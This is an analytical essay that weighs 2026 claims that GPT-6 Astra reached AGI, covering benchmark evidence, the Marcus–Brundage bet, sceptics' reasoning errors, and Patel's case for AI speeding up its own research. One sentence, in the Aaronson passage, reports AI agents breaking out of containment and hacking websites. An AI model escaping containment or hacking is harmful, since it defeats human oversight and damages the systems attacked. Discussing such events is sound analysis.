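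A more important example came within days of the Astra announcements, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This $1 million Millennium Prize Problem is about whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check and then verified it. The proof is excellent evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

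### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Brockman's case for an "AGI era" moved from one property to another. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes him as saying that models were "solving unsolved 100-year-old math problems" and that people could use them to speed up the economy and in their personal lives. He therefore thought it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The mathematics is evidence of performance in one field. It doesn't show that AI was speeding up the economy, and he gave no separate evidence for that.

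R&D World reports that in the spring, Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to be jagged but to have a high floor, so that it could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This usable definition depends on a system's worst results rather than its best. By September he was saying that he personally thought we had reached AGI. But solving a famous mathematics problem does not improve a system's worst results, and Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers ordinary office processes.

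Brockman may instead have meant "the AGI era" as a claim about history, which is how Bauschard (2026) reads it in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. The smartphone era also began with phones that lacked most of today's features. When asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was now more of a mission or spiritual concept (Huxiu, *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识*, 2026). Read this way, his statement may well turn out to be true, but no test of Astra could confirm or refute it.

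Three days after the release, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. The Free Press Journal reports that he cited how fast OpenAI's models had improved over four years and the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra. The rate of improvement and the amount of training hardware don't show what level Astra had reached on any of the four properties. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second declaration of the year. If AGI already existed in March, it could arrive in September only under a different definition. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

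The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, tried to supply the missing evidence. On 10 September it compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed over several decades, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't account for.

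Evidence from an earlier model is a reasonable guide to whether Astra can hold a conversation, but it comes from a different system. Some of the other tests need a body. In the coffee test, which the Society attributes to Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra couldn't take this test without a robot, so the lack of a result doesn't count as a failure.

The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, quickly mastering an unfamiliar video game, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Others are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre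 discovery. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task about proofs, but that task requires converting any proof, not just one. The standard is also very high for a test of generality, because an AI exactly as capable as an ordinary adult would fail at the book, the screenplay and the discovery, and so could not reach eight.

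Sorting the public evidence from September by property gives a clearer picture than any of the declarations.

| Property | Evidence about Astra | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Task breadth | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, 100% on ExploitBench (computer security) | Very strong performance in several technical fields, but not a high floor across everyday tasks |
| Autonomy | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Finishing many computer tasks alone, but not running a project for weeks |
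| World model | ARC-AGI-3 scores and the notes Astra wrote while playing | Building accurate models of small games with fixed rules |
| Economic substitution | Early users' accounts of faster work | Usefulness to workers, but not their replacement |

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, while its predecessor took 75 and succeeded less often. OpenAI also said that Astra took 2 minutes 51 seconds to complete a job search that would take a person five hours, about 100 times as long. But a single demonstration doesn't show how often Astra would succeed at such a task without help.

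The evidence that Astra builds world models impressed even Marcus, who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic ones. He called this "extraordinarily vindicating" and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

The evidence for economic substitution is the thinnest, as expected a few days after a release. Goertzel told Musser that Astra didn't do anything he couldn't do himself, but that it let him get more done. That is a real benefit, but he still has his job, so it isn't evidence of substitution.

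On this evidence, someone who defines AGI by breadth and performance, as Chen and his colleagues do, could reasonably say that Astra qualifies. But nobody had yet shown that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

### Taking one failure as proof of no progress

One failure refutes the claim that a system can do everything a person can. Sceptics often go on to assert that the system has achieved nothing general, but this doesn't follow, because a system that fails at one task may still be capable of thousands of others.

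*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how AI's progress in mathematics has overtaken sceptical conclusions. In 2023 people complained that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The complaint about addition was accurate, but anyone who concluded from it that language models would never be any good at mathematics was proved wrong within about three years.

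Marcus made a similar inference in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society. R&D World reports that his examples of "stupid things" included models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and models that drew five hands when he asked for three. He concluded that large language models were "deeply flawed imitators". Eleven months later he wrote that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He can fairly reply that Astra succeeded partly by building the kind of symbolic models he had always recommended. Still, the error in drawing hands was a poor predictor of how the next year's models would handle an unfamiliar game.

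A model can be bad at interpreting pictures and excellent at proofs, so its mistakes with one are weak evidence about its ability with the other. Mistakes with pictures are persuasive anyway because we would worry about the eyesight or the mind of an adult who couldn't count the hands in one.

People can misread low test scores as easily as high ones. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed to prove that language models couldn't handle anything new. Astra's results overturned that conclusion within six months, and some of the earlier weakness had come from the harness rather than the models.

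Sceptics also extrapolate from short trends. In the same lecture, Marcus argued that the benefits of making models bigger were running out, citing Meta's disappointing Llama 4 and his view that GPT-5 was "just okay". He was right that such trends aren't laws of nature, but predicting a long plateau from a couple of weak releases is no sounder than predicting a century of growth from a few good ones. Fable 5 and Astra came out the following year.

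In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains most about changing definitions. He writes that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to start worrying was when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize ones. Both had happened by September 2026. Aaronson objects to people who respond that nobody ever doubted it and then name the next thing that would really change their minds.

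Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of doing this. Marcus had helped develop the definition based on ten abilities, but he responded to Astra with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which Forrester thinks are more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is partly fair, since the two standards are quite different. But the bet is older than the definition, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra.

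Raising a standard can be honest. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so dropping chess as a test was right. Whether people raise a standard matters less than whether they say in advance which results would change their minds and then accept those results. Marcus and Brundage did the first of these when they wrote down ten tasks and a deadline.

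Blaming one system for another's failure is equally wrong. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is good evidence that the system in charge couldn't run a shop. But Huxiu published the story only a week after Astra's release, so nearly all of the losses must predate it.

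Huxiu also argues that people's disagreement over whether AI has crossed the threshold shows that AGI hasn't arrived, because they would no longer disagree if it had. But people have different thresholds in mind, so they could keep disagreeing about a system however capable it became.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make a more careful case against Chen and his colleagues. They argue that benchmark scores don't establish flexible competence in new situations, which they regard as the original meaning of AGI. This is a good reason to demand better tests. But they also describe current systems as "statistical approximations" that people have confused with intelligence. Even if that is accurate, it describes how the systems work, not how many tasks they can do.

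### From mathematics to AI research

Inferring one ability from another is reasonable when something links the two and there is evidence that the link holds for the systems in question. Patel's November 2026 argument is a good test because he reasons from mathematics to AI research, and then to everything else. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

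He doesn't claim that a system that can prove theorems can already do everything. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls GPT-6 narrow because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. (Even here he may be giving GPT-6 credit for a stronger model's proof.) His argument has four steps:

1. AI has improved fastest at well-defined problems whose solutions are easy to check, as in mathematics.
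2. Much of AI research consists of such problems. For example, developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before.
3. So AI will soon be as good at AI research as it is at mathematics.
4. Faster research will then improve AI at everything else, because advances in AI tend to be useful in many fields.

The inference from mathematics to AI research is fairly strong, because Patel identifies what the two have in common. He also argues that AI research needs less originality than people think. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it appeared in 2017 by combining existing ideas, which AI is good at.

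There is direct evidence from AI research as well as from mathematics. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That is the company's own measure, and it doesn't show how well Claude did the work.

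The philosopher Toby Ord objects that although AI has begun to automate proofs, there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He adds that mathematicians want to understand *why* something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works. His reply is a good one for AI research, but it would be a poor one for a field where the questions matter most.

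Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't game. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a system predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters a new video game. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the results useful. Designing tests is very close to the work Wu describes, so her objection holds, at least for now.

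Checking a result also takes more computation in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, but finding out whether a new training method works may require training a large model. When METR tried having agents speed up the training of a small model, experiments accounted for most of the cost. AI could therefore become as good at proposing training methods as it is at proving theorems and still make slower progress in AI research than in mathematics.

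The step from AI research to every other field is the weakest. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation and that it also worked for images. They also developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple code before those models became useful elsewhere. These are examples of general progress. But if the newest methods work best where answers are easy to check, faster research may mostly make systems even better at checkable tasks. Matching the best experts in every field also wouldn't show how soon employers would replace people.

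Others who accept that AI is speeding up research expect different dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate introduced by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

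Patel expects GPT-7 or GPT-8 to speed up AI research so much that, within a year, AI will be generally capable in the way people are. His complaint about video editing suggests a way to test this. If AI takes over most of that research and still can't edit his videos a year later, progress on easily measured tasks will not have carried over to one that depends on taste.
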